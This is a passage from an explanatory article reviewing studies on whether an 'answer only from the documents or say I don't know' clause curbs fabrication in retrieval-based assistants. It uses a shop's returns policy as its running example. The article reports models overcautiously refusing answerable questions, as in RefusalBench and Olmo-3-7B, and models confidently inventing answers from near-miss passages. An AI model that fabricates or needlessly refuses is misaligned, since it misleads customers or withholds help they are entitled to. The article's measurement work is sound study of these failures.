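Kalai and colleagues also give an example of a model ignoring a condition much like an abstention clause. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

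The arithmetic shows that such tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from them. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Also, not all training discourages abstention, as the tuned version of Gemma3-27B demonstrates.

One possible explanation is that models learn to abstain when a document is obviously useless and to guess when it seems close to giving an answer. Yeh and Li's figures are consistent with this. On trivia questions that Gemma3-27B could not answer unaided, the tuned version gave a wrong answer 1.9% of the time with an unrelated document and 25.1% of the time with a near miss. The shop's passage about unopened goods is a near miss, so the 25.1% figure is more relevant.

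### What happens inside the model

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The hidden state of the prompt's last token in the final layer determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Researchers can compare hidden states across prompts, or alter them and see whether the answer changes.

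Yeh and Li compared the hidden states of three models when the prompt contained no document, a relevant document, a near miss or an unrelated document. Unrelated documents moved the final hidden state far from its no-document position, often further than relevant ones did. The further it moved, the more often the model declined to answer. In Llama4-17B, the hidden states for prompts with unrelated documents had separated from the others by layer 23. Those for relevant documents and near misses remained mixed until around layer 35 and had not fully separated by the final layer. This overlap may be why near misses produce so many wrong answers.

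Yeh and Li interpret the movement as a sign that the model detects useless text and enters a refusal mode. They measured a correlation and did not alter the hidden states to see whether the model would then abstain.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) did make such alterations in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, although they studied the choice between context and memory rather than abstention. They trained small models from the Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 families on pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question and the same false statement (for example, that the capital of France is London), but one added "Only listen to the context" and the other "Ignore the context". After training, the models followed these instructions with 85–95% accuracy.

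The researchers then copied internal values from one prompt's run into the other's to find the layers where the instruction took effect. In a single layer of each model, they found one direction in the hidden state that encoded which source the model would follow. They could switch the answer between London and Paris by changing a single number, the hidden state's value along that direction. This also worked in versions of the models without the special training, even when the prompt didn't say which source to use.

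This is the most direct evidence that a restriction clause could work by changing an internal setting the model already has. But the experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and contexts that always contained an answer. It is a guess that the largest commercial models have the same setting, or that an abstention clause acts through it.

Other measurements suggest that the outcome of the competition becomes visible in the later layers. Fouilhé and colleagues calculated which of the two answers the hidden state favoured at each layer, and in every model family the answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Yeh and Li found that a relevant document changed the hidden state considerably in the middle layers, but that in later layers the state moved back towards where it would be without a document. They take this to mean that the later layers give more weight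 to internal knowledge. That would help to explain why the tuned Gemma3-27B still answered 27.8% of the harder trivia questions wrongly when given a relevant document. This too is an interpretation, since they did not test whether changing those layers would correct the answers.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* and concluded that the mechanisms for resolving conflicts between retrieved evidence and a model's memory "remain unclear". The 2026 studies add detail about where in the network the difference appears, but they do not explain why a given model follows the passage in one case and its memory in another.

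A developer who wants to know which passage led to a wrong promise about opened headphones will learn more by removing passages and running the question again than by asking the model. Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B about nine documents for each of 200 questions and asked it which one, if removed, would change its decision most. Naphade then removed the documents one at a time and found that the model had named the right one for only 26% of the questions.

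## Answers with and without the instruction

To learn what its instruction achieves, the shop has to ask the same model the same questions with the same passages, once with the instruction and once without it. A low rate of fabrication with the instruction in place is weak evidence that the instruction works, because the model might have declined the same questions anyway. If the shop also changed the model or the documents, it couldn't tell which change caused a difference in the answers.

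Replacing the whole prompt causes a similar problem. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) reports that LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, had a hallucination rate of 32% to 40% with a prompt template from LangChain's online collection and about 16% with another. The wording clearly mattered, but we can't tell from these figures which words made the difference.

The comparison also needs a lot of questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave older open models multiple-choice questions and changed only the form of the prompt, such as the order of the options. On a medical test, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point, yet the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions under at least one form. So if a model answers a customer's question without the instruction but says "I don't know" with it, the instruction may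 not be the reason. Averages over several hundred questions are more trustworthy.

### Invented facts in Balzac's novels

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) made this kind of comparison with four models in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They condensed Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories of about 2 million tokens, to the lengths they needed. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into the text, which no model could have learned in training.

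Each quiz had 30 questions. Ten asked for a fact stated in the text (extraction), ten required a conclusion from the stated facts (inference), and ten asked about something the text did not contain (faithfulness). The researchers used ten text lengths, up to the maximum each model accepts, and placed the facts at ten positions, which made 100 quizzes per model for each prompt. GPT-5-mini graded the answers. A person regraded 60 of them and gave the same grade to 59.

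The standard prompt told the model to look for the information in the story and, if the story did not state it, to give the most logical answer that could be "directly and clearly inferred from the text". The stricter prompt kept these instructions and added one item. If the information was neither stated nor implied, the model had to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story." This item also prohibited assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up."

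Both prompts therefore restricted the answers to the text. The comparison measures only the effect of adding an abstention clause with a ban on invention, so it doesn't show how much a complete faithfulness instruction would change the results. ClashEval's strict and loose prompts instead varied the restriction and left out abstention. The table gives the percentage of correct responses without and with the added item, averaged over all lengths and positions.

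| Model | Faithfulness | Extraction | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1 → 89.8 | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 |
| Deepseek-v3.2 | 86.7 → 91.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 86.5 → 87.0 | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 83.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 |

Without permission to decline, the models still avoided inventing answers to 74% to 87% of the questions about facts missing from the documents. Adding that permission cut ChatGPT-5-mini's fabrications from 25.9% of those questions to 10.2%, helped Deepseek-v3.2 somewhat and made almost no difference to Gemini-2.5-flash. Claude-4.5-haiku's score fell slightly, although Ebrahimzadeh and Salili write that the stricter prompt "universally tightens" the models' behaviour.

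ChatGPT-5-mini gained the most from the instruction but also had the largest losses. With a text of 272,000 tokens, the longest it accepts, the instruction lowered its extraction score from 89% to 72% and its inference score from 88% to 68%. The model more often replied that facts were not mentioned when they were in the text. At the nine shorter lengths, its extraction score fell by about 5 points on average. The shop's assistant has a few short passages in its prompt, so it is much closer to the short end of this range.

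A high faithfulness score can also be misleading, because a model that declined every question would score 100%. In a further test, the researchers scattered ten facts through a full-length text, most of them near the middle, and ChatGPT-5-mini came close to declining every question. The clause raised its faithfulness from 80% to 100% but reduced both extraction and inference from 60% to zero.

That result comes from one quiz per prompt. The model also had to answer all 30 questions in one reply, and each "Not mentioned" it wrote may have made the next one more likely. An assistant that answers one customer at a time is less exposed to this effect.

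### How bad a fabrication has to be

Suppose that the shop's assistant behaves like ChatGPT-5-mini and receives 1,000 questions, and that its passages contain the answers to 800 of them. The overall scores then give:

fabrications avoided = 200 × (0.259 - 0.102) ≈ 31

correct answers lost = 800 × (0.964 - 0.903) ≈ 49

The clause avoids 31 fabrications and loses 49 correct answers, so it is worth having if one fabrication is more than about 1.6 times as bad as one lost answer. With the full-length text, it avoids 34 fabrications and loses 136 correct answers, which raises the threshold to 4.

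For the shop, a lost answer usually means a customer has to write to the staff. A fabrication may mean a customer posts back opened headphones and the shop refuses them, or the shop accepts goods it can't resell. The shop could reasonably judge a fabrication to be more than four times as bad as a lost answer, though a quiz app's developer might not.

In general, the clause pays if:

F/L > a/(1 - a) × (c₀ - c₁)/(f₀ - f₁)

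F is the harm of a fabrication, and L is the harm of a lost answer. The share of questions that the context can answer is a. Of those questions, the model answers a share c₀ correctly without the clause and c₁ with it. Of the rest, it fabricates answers to a share f₀ without the clause and f₁ with it.

The threshold depends heavily on a. With ChatGPT-5-mini's overall scores, it is about 0.4 if the passages answer half of the questions and about 7.4 if they answer 95%. A shop that fills the gaps in its returns pages therefore benefits less from the clause, because it has fewer fabrications to prevent and more good answers to lose.

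The formula assumes that the test scores carry over to real customers, that every fabrication does the same harm, that every lost answer does the same harm, and that correct abstentions do no harm. It applies only when the clause reduces fabrication, so it can't be used for Claude-4.5-haiku.

Abstaining on an answerable question does not always lose a correct answer, because the model would sometimes have answered wrongly. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how often this happens with three small open models and 1,000 questions. The study compared two prompts that contained a restriction clause, one of which also had an abstention clause. When the passages contained the answer, the models answered 91.7% of questions without the abstention clause and 79.3% with it. The clause turned 378 answers into abstentions, but only 45.8% of those answers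 had been right.

The clause also withdraws wrong answers to answerable questions, and counting this benefit can reverse the conclusion. On the same mix of 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, Setiawan's figures imply that the clause would lose about 46 correct answers and avoid 12 fabrications, so it is worthwhile only if a fabrication is at least about 4 times as harmful as a lost correct answer. But it would also withdraw about 55 wrong answers to answerable questions. If those are as harmful as fabrications, the threshold drops to about 0.7, and the clause is worthwhile even if a fabrication is slightly less harmful than a lost correct answer.

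### Plainly absent answers and near misses

The fabrication rates in the formula depend on what the passages contain instead of the answer. If a customer asks about headphones and the retriever returns a page about gift cards, the model has much less material for a wrong answer than if the retriever returns a passage about unopened goods.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, ran a very small test of this. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini fabricated answers to 1 of 10 questions when the context was empty or plainly lacked the answer, and to 3 of 10 when the context was on topic but lacked the answer. With the instruction, it fabricated no answers to either type of question, but it declined 1 of the 10 answerable questions.

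Ten questions are too few to show that an instruction to answer only from supplied documents prevents fabrication. In *The 0% RAG result failed the harder test* (2026), the engineer Wei-Cheng Chiu describes a personal test that began with ten questions whose answers were nowhere in the documents. The model fabricated answers to four of them without the instruction and to none with it. Chiu then used 100 of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, which closely resemble questions the text can answer. The model fabricated answers to 78 of these without the instruction and to 48 with it.

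The instruction prevented 30 fabrications in the harder test, but 48 still occurred. The first test alone would have led people to expect none.

Better retrieval did not help with the near misses. Chiu added a program that sorts the retrieved passages again by relevance, and accuracy on answerable questions rose from 70% to 81%. Fabrications on the unanswerable ones rose from 48 to 52 with the instruction and from 78 to 86 without it, but these changes are small enough to be chance. A better search finds the right passage more often when there is one, but otherwise it returns a wrong passage that is easier to mistake for an answer.

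The models Setiawan tested were about as small as Chiu's but did much better on near misses. Each unanswerable question came with five passages that the retriever ranked highly but did not contain the answer. Even without the abstention clause, two of the three models answered less than 4% of these questions. The third, Phi-4-mini, answered 26.7% of the questions in one of the two sets without the clause and 1% with it.

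The reply format is probably part of the explanation. Setiawan required every reply to state either "answer" or "abstain", so even the prompt without the clause offered a way to decline. The passages may also have been less misleading than those in SQuAD 2.0. A retriever picks passages that share words and topics with the question, whereas the SQuAD 2.0 crowdworkers wrote each question to fit a particular paragraph. The shop's case is closer to SQuAD 2.0, because the customer's question and the passage differ only in whether the goods have been opened.

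Near misses can also make the abstention clause do more harm when the answer is present. Setiawan took questions that models had answered correctly from five useful passages and replaced two of the passages with near misses. The models then wrongly declined 2.2% of the questions without the clause and 8.7% with it. The shop may have the same problem if its retriever finds the correct returns policy along with several similar ones.

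### Newer models that run their own searches

Many newer systems let the model choose its own search terms and search again if the results are poor. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested an abstention clause in such a system, with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question twice, once with the full index and once with every passage containing the answer removed.

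Both prompts told the model to write "unknown" if it could not answer. The second also required "unknown" if the search results contained no evidence for an answer. The comparison therefore measures the effect of making abstention depend on the documents as well as on the model's ability to answer. The table gives percentages without and with the added sentence for 257 questions that people had typed into Google. The first three columns of figures are for the index without the answers, and the last is for the full index. Some runs on the index without the answers ended with no final answer.

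| Model | "Unknown" | Wrong answer | Correct answer from memory | Correct with full index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 → 21.4 | 52.9 → 50.6 | 41.6 → 22.2 | 54.1 → 54.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 → 11.3 | 35.0 → 30.0 | 35.0 → 31.1 | 46.7 → 47.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 24.9 | 50.6 → 48.6 | 14.8 → 9.7 | 43.6 → 44.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 → 33.5 | 69.6 → 59.9 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 35.8 → 36.2 |

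None of the four models lost accuracy on the answerable questions, a better result than ChatGPT-5-mini's in the Balzac test. One reason may be that these models could search again. When the index lacked the answer, the added sentence raised Claude Opus 5.5's average from 2.3 to 4.0 searches per question. If it had the same effect with the full index, the model would have had more chances to find the right passage before giving up.

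The instruction removed few wrong answers from Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model in the test. With the instruction, the model wrote "unknown" for 54 more of the 257 questions. It gave 50 fewer correct answers from memory and only 6 fewer wrong ones, so the instruction mostly stopped leakage. Qwen3-32B had few correct answers from memory to lose, and nearly all of its extra abstentions replaced wrong answers.

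Whether this counts as success depends on the system's purpose. Someone looking up a historical date loses a correct answer and gains nothing, but the shop wants its assistant to stop answering from memory. Even with the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about half of the unanswerable questions wrongly. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the automatic scoring could mark a correct answer as wrong if its wording differed from the reference.

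### The wording of the clause

The condition given for abstaining has a large effect. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) gave models multiple-choice mathematics questions with the correct option removed, and told them that they could abstain and would lose a point for a wrong choice. Each model got only questions it had answered correctly every time when the correct option was present. One instruction told the model to abstain if it was uncertain, another told it to abstain if no option was valid, and a third mentioned only the scoring.

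With the instruction about uncertainty, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option 32.5% of the time, about as often as when the prompt mentioned only the scoring. With the instruction about invalid options, the rate fell to 9.1%. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 21.5% of the time with the first instruction and 12.8% with the second. The questions came without documents, but the result supports wording the shop's clause as "If the passages do not contain the answer" rather than "If you are not sure".

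Kim and Jung also varied the stated penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points, which made hardly any difference. But their test provides little evidence about the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose, because with no valid option left, abstaining is the best choice whatever the penalty.

Emphasizing the instruction to abstain can make a model abstain too often. *PrismRAG* (2025), a study of ways to make RAG answers more accurate, compared two versions of a prompt with step-by-step instructions. The original already had an abstention instruction in its description of the task, and the other version stressed in the steps that the model should say "I don't know" if the information was insufficient. The emphasis reduced hallucinated answers from 18.7% to 15.5% of all questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 69.2% to 63.2%, a loss of nearly two correct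 answers for each hallucination avoided. A developer who repeats the abstention clause to be safe may mostly be adding refusals.

Asking the model to reason about whether the context is sufficient had a similar drawback in Setiawan's test. With the mixture of useful passages and near misses, it raised the rate of wrongly declined questions from 8.7% to 11.5%. It could hardly reduce fabrication on near misses any further, because the plain clause had already brought that close to zero.

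Developers sometimes add to the prompt an example of a question the model should decline. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested this with 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their prompt already told the models to mark unanswerable questions and gave two examples of answerable ones. They then added a near-miss example of an unanswerable one, a question about gallbladder stones paired with a report describing a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed.

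The example made 12 of the 13 models decline more of the answerable questions, but only 7 gave fewer false answers to unanswerable ones. Across all the models, it removed 73 false answers and introduced 18 new ones. It also removed 272 answers to answerable questions, about three-quarters of them good. Sinha and McDonald report that about three good answers were lost for each false one removed. They tested only one such example, so another might do better. The shop could try an example about opened goods, but it would then need to check that the assistant still answers questions about unopened ones.

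### The position of the clause and earlier messages

OpenAI and Google Cloud give different advice about where to put instructions. None of these comparisons moves the same sentence from before the documents to after them, so none settles the matter. Chandradevan and colleagues come closest to such a test. In another part of their test, when the index lacked the answer, the search tool returned only a message that it had found nothing reliable. They then added a sentence to this message suggesting a different search or the answer "unknown".

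On the Google questions, adding the sentence to the message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate from 34.2% to 69.6%, but Claude Opus 5.5's only from 2.7% to 5.4%. With a sentence in the system prompt instead, Haiku's rate was 24.9% and Opus's rose to 21.4%. Position was not the only difference, because the message also replaced the passages and the system prompt did not. Still, the results give developers reason to test both places for each model.

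A vague warning from the search tool had almost no effect on how often Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained. The model abstained on 17.5% of the questions when the tool returned the usual passages with a notice that they might be irrelevant, compared with 15.6% without the notice.

Earlier messages in a conversation can affect answers as much as the instruction does. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared prompts with and without a previous message that stated a claim. When the evidence was neutral and the assistant had stated the claim confidently, the abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss, both open models. When a user insisted on the claim instead, the rate rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and hardly changed for Gemma. The wording of the request may explain the rise, because the user asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that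 it could not counted as an abstention.

If the shop's assistant has mistakenly told a customer that opened headphones can be returned, it may be less likely to say "I don't know" when the customer asks again. The shop should test its clause on conversations that already contain a mistake as well as on opening questions.

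## Recognising when the documents do not hold the answer

The model has to work out whether an abstention clause applies. The shop's clause does nothing if the model treats the rule for unopened goods as an answer about opened ones. The clause can make a model more cautious, but it doesn't make the model any better at telling documents that answer the question from documents that only come close.

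Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 200 questions. The passages contain the answer to 100 of them and are near misses for the other 100. The figures below are invented and grouped by how well the passages seem to the model to answer each question.

| The passages seem to answer the question | Sufficient context | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 80 | 20 |
| Possibly | 15 | 30 |
| Not at all | 5 | 50 |

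Without the clause, the model might answer unless the passages seem useless. It then declines 5 questions that it should answer and answers 50 that it should decline. If the clause makes it answer only when the passages clearly seem to hold the answer, it declines 20 answerable questions and answers 20 unanswerable ones. More caution would not help, because the model would have to give up its 80 good answers to avoid the last 20 bad ones. To do better, it would need to distinguish those 80 questions from those 20.

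### The same question with and without its answer

Many tests use one set of questions for sufficient contexts and another for insufficient ones. A model that declines to answer the second set may be reacting to something odd about the questions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, avoid this by keeping the question and changing only the context. Each of the 3,344 items in their benchmark, PFaithBench, has a question, a sufficient context and an insufficient context that differs from it as little as possible.

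One question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The original passage, on private schooling in the United States, mentions the beginnings of "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The altered passage omits "in Massachusetts in 1852" but is otherwise identical, and still includes the dates of four Supreme Court cases from 1923 to 1976. A model may therefore answer with one of those four dates, or give the correct year from its training data even though the passage no longer contains it.

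The researchers took their questions from existing datasets. For 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one passage, they replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model removed the answer or made it vague, and two postgraduate students discarded the rewrites that still contained enough evidence to answer the question. They discarded more than a fifth, which suggests that removing an answer completely is fairly hard.

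Every model received both clauses. The prompt told it to answer "based only on the provided contexts", not to guess, and to write "I don't know" if the contexts were insufficient. It also warned that they might be. Another language model then labelled each reply as correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). With y⁺ for the reply to the sufficient context and y⁻ for the reply to the insufficient one, the main measures are:

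over-answering = P(y⁻ is C or W)

over-abstention = P(y⁺ is IDK)

leakage = P(y⁻ is C)

A model that replies "1925" or "1852" to the altered passage about Massachusetts is over-answering. The reply "1852" also counts as leakage, because that year isn't in the passage. Replying "I don't know" to the original passage is over-abstention. Suggesting 1852 after a warning that the passage doesn't give the year counts as an answer, although some users would appreciate the warning.

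### What the models did

Zhang and colleagues tested 27 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Twelve have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers tested these twelve with the mode on and off and counted each version separately, for a total of 39 models. Over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39. The table gives some of the averages across the four parts of the benchmark.

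| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% |

Olmo-3-7B over-answered least, but only because it declined so many questions. Suppose again that the shop's passages contain the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions. At these rates, Gemma-4-31B would answer 46 questions that it should decline and decline 60 that it should answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures would be 24 and 387. Choosing Olmo would mean about 15 extra refusals for every over-answer avoided, which few shops would accept.

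The benchmark pairs a sufficient context with an insufficient one for each question. Gemma-4-31B answered with the sufficient context and declined with the insufficient one for 69.9% of the items. Together with its two error rates, this means that it answered both times for about 22.7%, declined both times for about 7.2%, and made the wrong decision both times for only about 0.3%. So when it failed, it nearly always made the same decision for both contexts.

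Turning on the built-in reasoning mode increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models. In Qwen3.6-27B the rate doubled, while over-abstention fell by only about 4 percentage points. The model seems to have begun answering many questions like the "possibly" cases in the invented table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be responsible, since it can reward guessing, but they did not test that explanation on these models. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning even when the built-in mode was off, which makes the comparison less clear.

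Qwen3.5-9B was the clear exception. With reasoning on, its over-answering fell by almost half, and it handled 74.7% of the pairs properly, more than any other model in the study. But in Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family, over-answering rose from 30.4% to 53.5% with reasoning on. The study doesn't explain the difference. A developer evidently can't infer from a model's size or family how reasoning will affect it.

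The models did worst on questions that need several passages. Gemma-4-31B over-answered 38.8% of these but no more than 20% in any other part of the benchmark. Suppose one of the shop's pages puts opened goods in the same category as clearance items, and another gives the rule for clearance items. If the retriever finds only the first page, the model has half of the answer and has to make up only the clearance rule to finish it. The researchers kept all 1,000 of these items, so a few of the altered contexts may still have supported an answer, which could explain some of the gap.

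Depending on the family, 15% to 41% of the over-answers matched the reference answer. The real share of correct answers from memory is higher, because a quarter of each average comes from items with a deliberately false reference answer, where a true answer from memory counts as wrong. Even without those items, wrong answers make up a large part of the over-answering in every family, which is more worrying than if the models had only given correct answers they were supposed to withhold. Leakage also tended to increase with model size within a family.

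Some models seem to say "I don't know" when they doubt the passage, even if it contains an answer. The items with false reference answers use the same 791 questions as another part of the benchmark, but with a passage that contradicts known facts. The model should still give the passage's answer. When the passage was false instead of true, over-abstention rose from 8.9% to 13.3% for Gemma-4-31B and from 13.9% to 45.8% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. For example, a shop's AI assistant might not tell customers about an unusually generous returns policy.

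PFaithBench didn't test models without the instruction, so it can't show how many errors the instruction prevented. It also tested none of the leading closed models, but Claude Opus 5.5's many wrong answers in Chandradevan and colleagues' search test suggest that they have the same weakness.

### Declining for the right reason

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed and colleagues introduced one of six defects into each question or its context. The benchmark includes closed models, though they date from 2024 and 2025. One part has a single document per question, and the other has ten passages per question, up to half of them relevant.

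With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, 73.0%. With ten passages, the best was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed only 36.1%. These figures make the models look worse at abstaining than they were, because they had to refuse with a code naming the defect, and a refusal counted only if the code was right. GPT-4o missed just 4.3% of the refusals it should have made with one document, but it named the right reason for only 54.1% of the refusals it did make:

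refusal accuracy = 0.957 × 0.541 ≈ 0.52

GPT-4o therefore scores about 52%, although it declined almost 96% of the questions it should have declined. The 96% is the relevant figure if the shop only needs its assistant to avoid inventing a rule, and the 52% is the relevant one if the assistant should also tell customers what is wrong or tell staff which page to fix.

GPT-4o achieved the 96% by refusing most questions, including 62.8% of those it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini declined only 17.8% of the questions it should have answered, but failed to refuse 21.5% of those it should have refused. Models that missed fewer refusals generally made more unnecessary ones (the correlation was -0.78 with one document). We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how cautious they were and less in how well they recognised a defect.

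The "answerable" questions in *RefusalBench* have only mild defects, such as a slight ambiguity that the rest of the passage resolves, so the 62.8% doesn't mean that GPT-4o would refuse most of a shop's ordinary questions. An expert who checked a sample of the one-document items approved 93.1% of them, so a few of the refusals may also have been reasonable.

The models handled missing information better than any other defect. With one document, their accuracy on it ranged from 76% to 98%, while no model got above 31.1% on questions that asked for the wrong level of detail. But the models also used the code for missing information as a catch-all, so these scores are less reassuring for the customer with the opened headphones than they look. A model that gave this code every time would score 100% on missing information without recognising it. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and less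 than 52% on every other defect.

When given ten passages, Amazon's Nova-Premier answered 53.7% of the questions it should have declined, which is a reason not to add more text as a precaution. If none of the extra passages contains the right rule, they only add sentences the model could mistake for it.

Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence on a five-level scale. Between 73% and 99% of replies, depending on the model, came with the highest rating. Replies with that rating were right 68.5% of the time for Claude 4 Sonnet and 40.6% of the time for GPT-4.1. This is another reason not to begin the clause with "If you are not sure", because models like these nearly always report high confidence. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

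### Whether documents make a model bolder

A document that is related to the question but doesn't contain the answer can be worse than no document. In 2024, Joren and colleagues had people judge whether the contexts for 115 difficult questions were sufficient to answer them, and 52 of the contexts were not. The table shows how five models responded when given those 52 contexts.

| Model | Wrong answer | Abstained | Correct answer |
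|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

The prompt told the models to answer only from the supplied documents but didn't say they could decline to answer. They still abstained at least half of the time. Each question accounts for about 2 percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

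Joren and colleagues also compared answers with and without documents on larger sets of questions. When the models were given documents, the share of questions on which they abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of this drop was appropriate because many of the documents contained the answer, although the researchers describe it as a paradox of retrieval.

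More troublingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context, which may be harder, but that seems unlikely to account for a more than sixfold increase. Their explanation is that any context at all seems to make the model more confident. A model that would have declined to answer a question about this shop with no context may answer it when given a sentence about returns.

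But documents can also make a model refuse questions it could answer without them. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave small Qwen and Llama models ten retrieved passages, none of which contained the answer. The models refused many more of the questions that they had reliably answered from memory. In the researchers' example, the model is asked when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended and given a passage about the first Olympic monobob event, held six days before the closing ceremony. The model can give the date of the ceremony from memory, but it replies "I don't know".

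Zhou and colleagues call this reply over-refusal because they want the model to use everything it knows, but the same reply would be right under the shop's restriction clause.

It is not clear why unhelpful documents made some models more likely to answer and others more likely to decline. The studies used different models and prompts, which may be enough to explain it, but the questions may matter too. Zhou and colleagues used simple questions that a single document can answer, so a passage either has the fact or doesn't. Many of the questions in the 2024 study required several facts, and a context with some of them gives the model part of an answer. This would fit the PFaithBench results, in which over-answering was worst on questions that needed several passages, but none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

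Asking a question several times and checking whether the answer changes might help identify a guess. Zhou and colleagues asked each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. They compared confidence with correctness using the Brier score, the average of (confidence - outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. They left refusals out of the calculation.

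For the Llama model, the score was 0.127 without documents, 0.026 when one of the ten passages contained the answer, and 0.192 when none of them did. So when the documents contained the answer, agreement between repeated answers was a good sign that the model was right, but it was a much poorer sign when they didn't. If the shop's assistant gives the same rule for opened headphones every time, that is not much evidence that the rule exists.

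### Scores on long answers from documents

Companies often compare their models on FACTS Grounding, a test that requires a long answer based on a supplied document. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of frontier models, describes the test. The documents have up to 32,000 tokens and cover medicine, law, finance, retail and technology. Three language models judge the responses. They first disqualify any response that doesn't address the request, so that a model can't score well by writing almost nothing. Each judge then decides whether the response is fully grounded in the document.

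In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced results for an updated version of the test. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average across the four tests in the suite, but on this test it scored about 5 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it replaced, a difference larger than the margins of error. A newer and generally better model can therefore be worse at keeping to a document. These results predate Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

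One unsupported detail is enough to fail a long response, so a score of 62.1% doesn't mean that 38% of the model's claims were unsupported. The score also doesn't measure over-answering. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a perfect over-answering rate of zero on PFaithBench but would fail FACTS Grounding completely. For the shop, FACTS Grounding is more relevant to a customer who asks for a summary of the whole returns policy than to the one with the opened headphones.

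HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, is closer to how people use an assistant. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* (February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, the best result in the test. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search hallucinated in 38.2%.

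The researchers distinguished between citing a source that doesn't exist and adding details that the cited source doesn't support. On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of the first error from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search, the second error was about four times as common as the first. The shop's assistant could make the second error by linking to the real returns page and adding a rule for opened goods that isn't on it. Customers who see the link may be less likely to check the rule.

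### Guessing without documents

More recent figures are available for a related behaviour. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which asks models factual questions without giving them any documents. As The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* explains, it measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. With W for the number of wrong answers and A for the number of abstentions, the firm's "hallucination rate" is:

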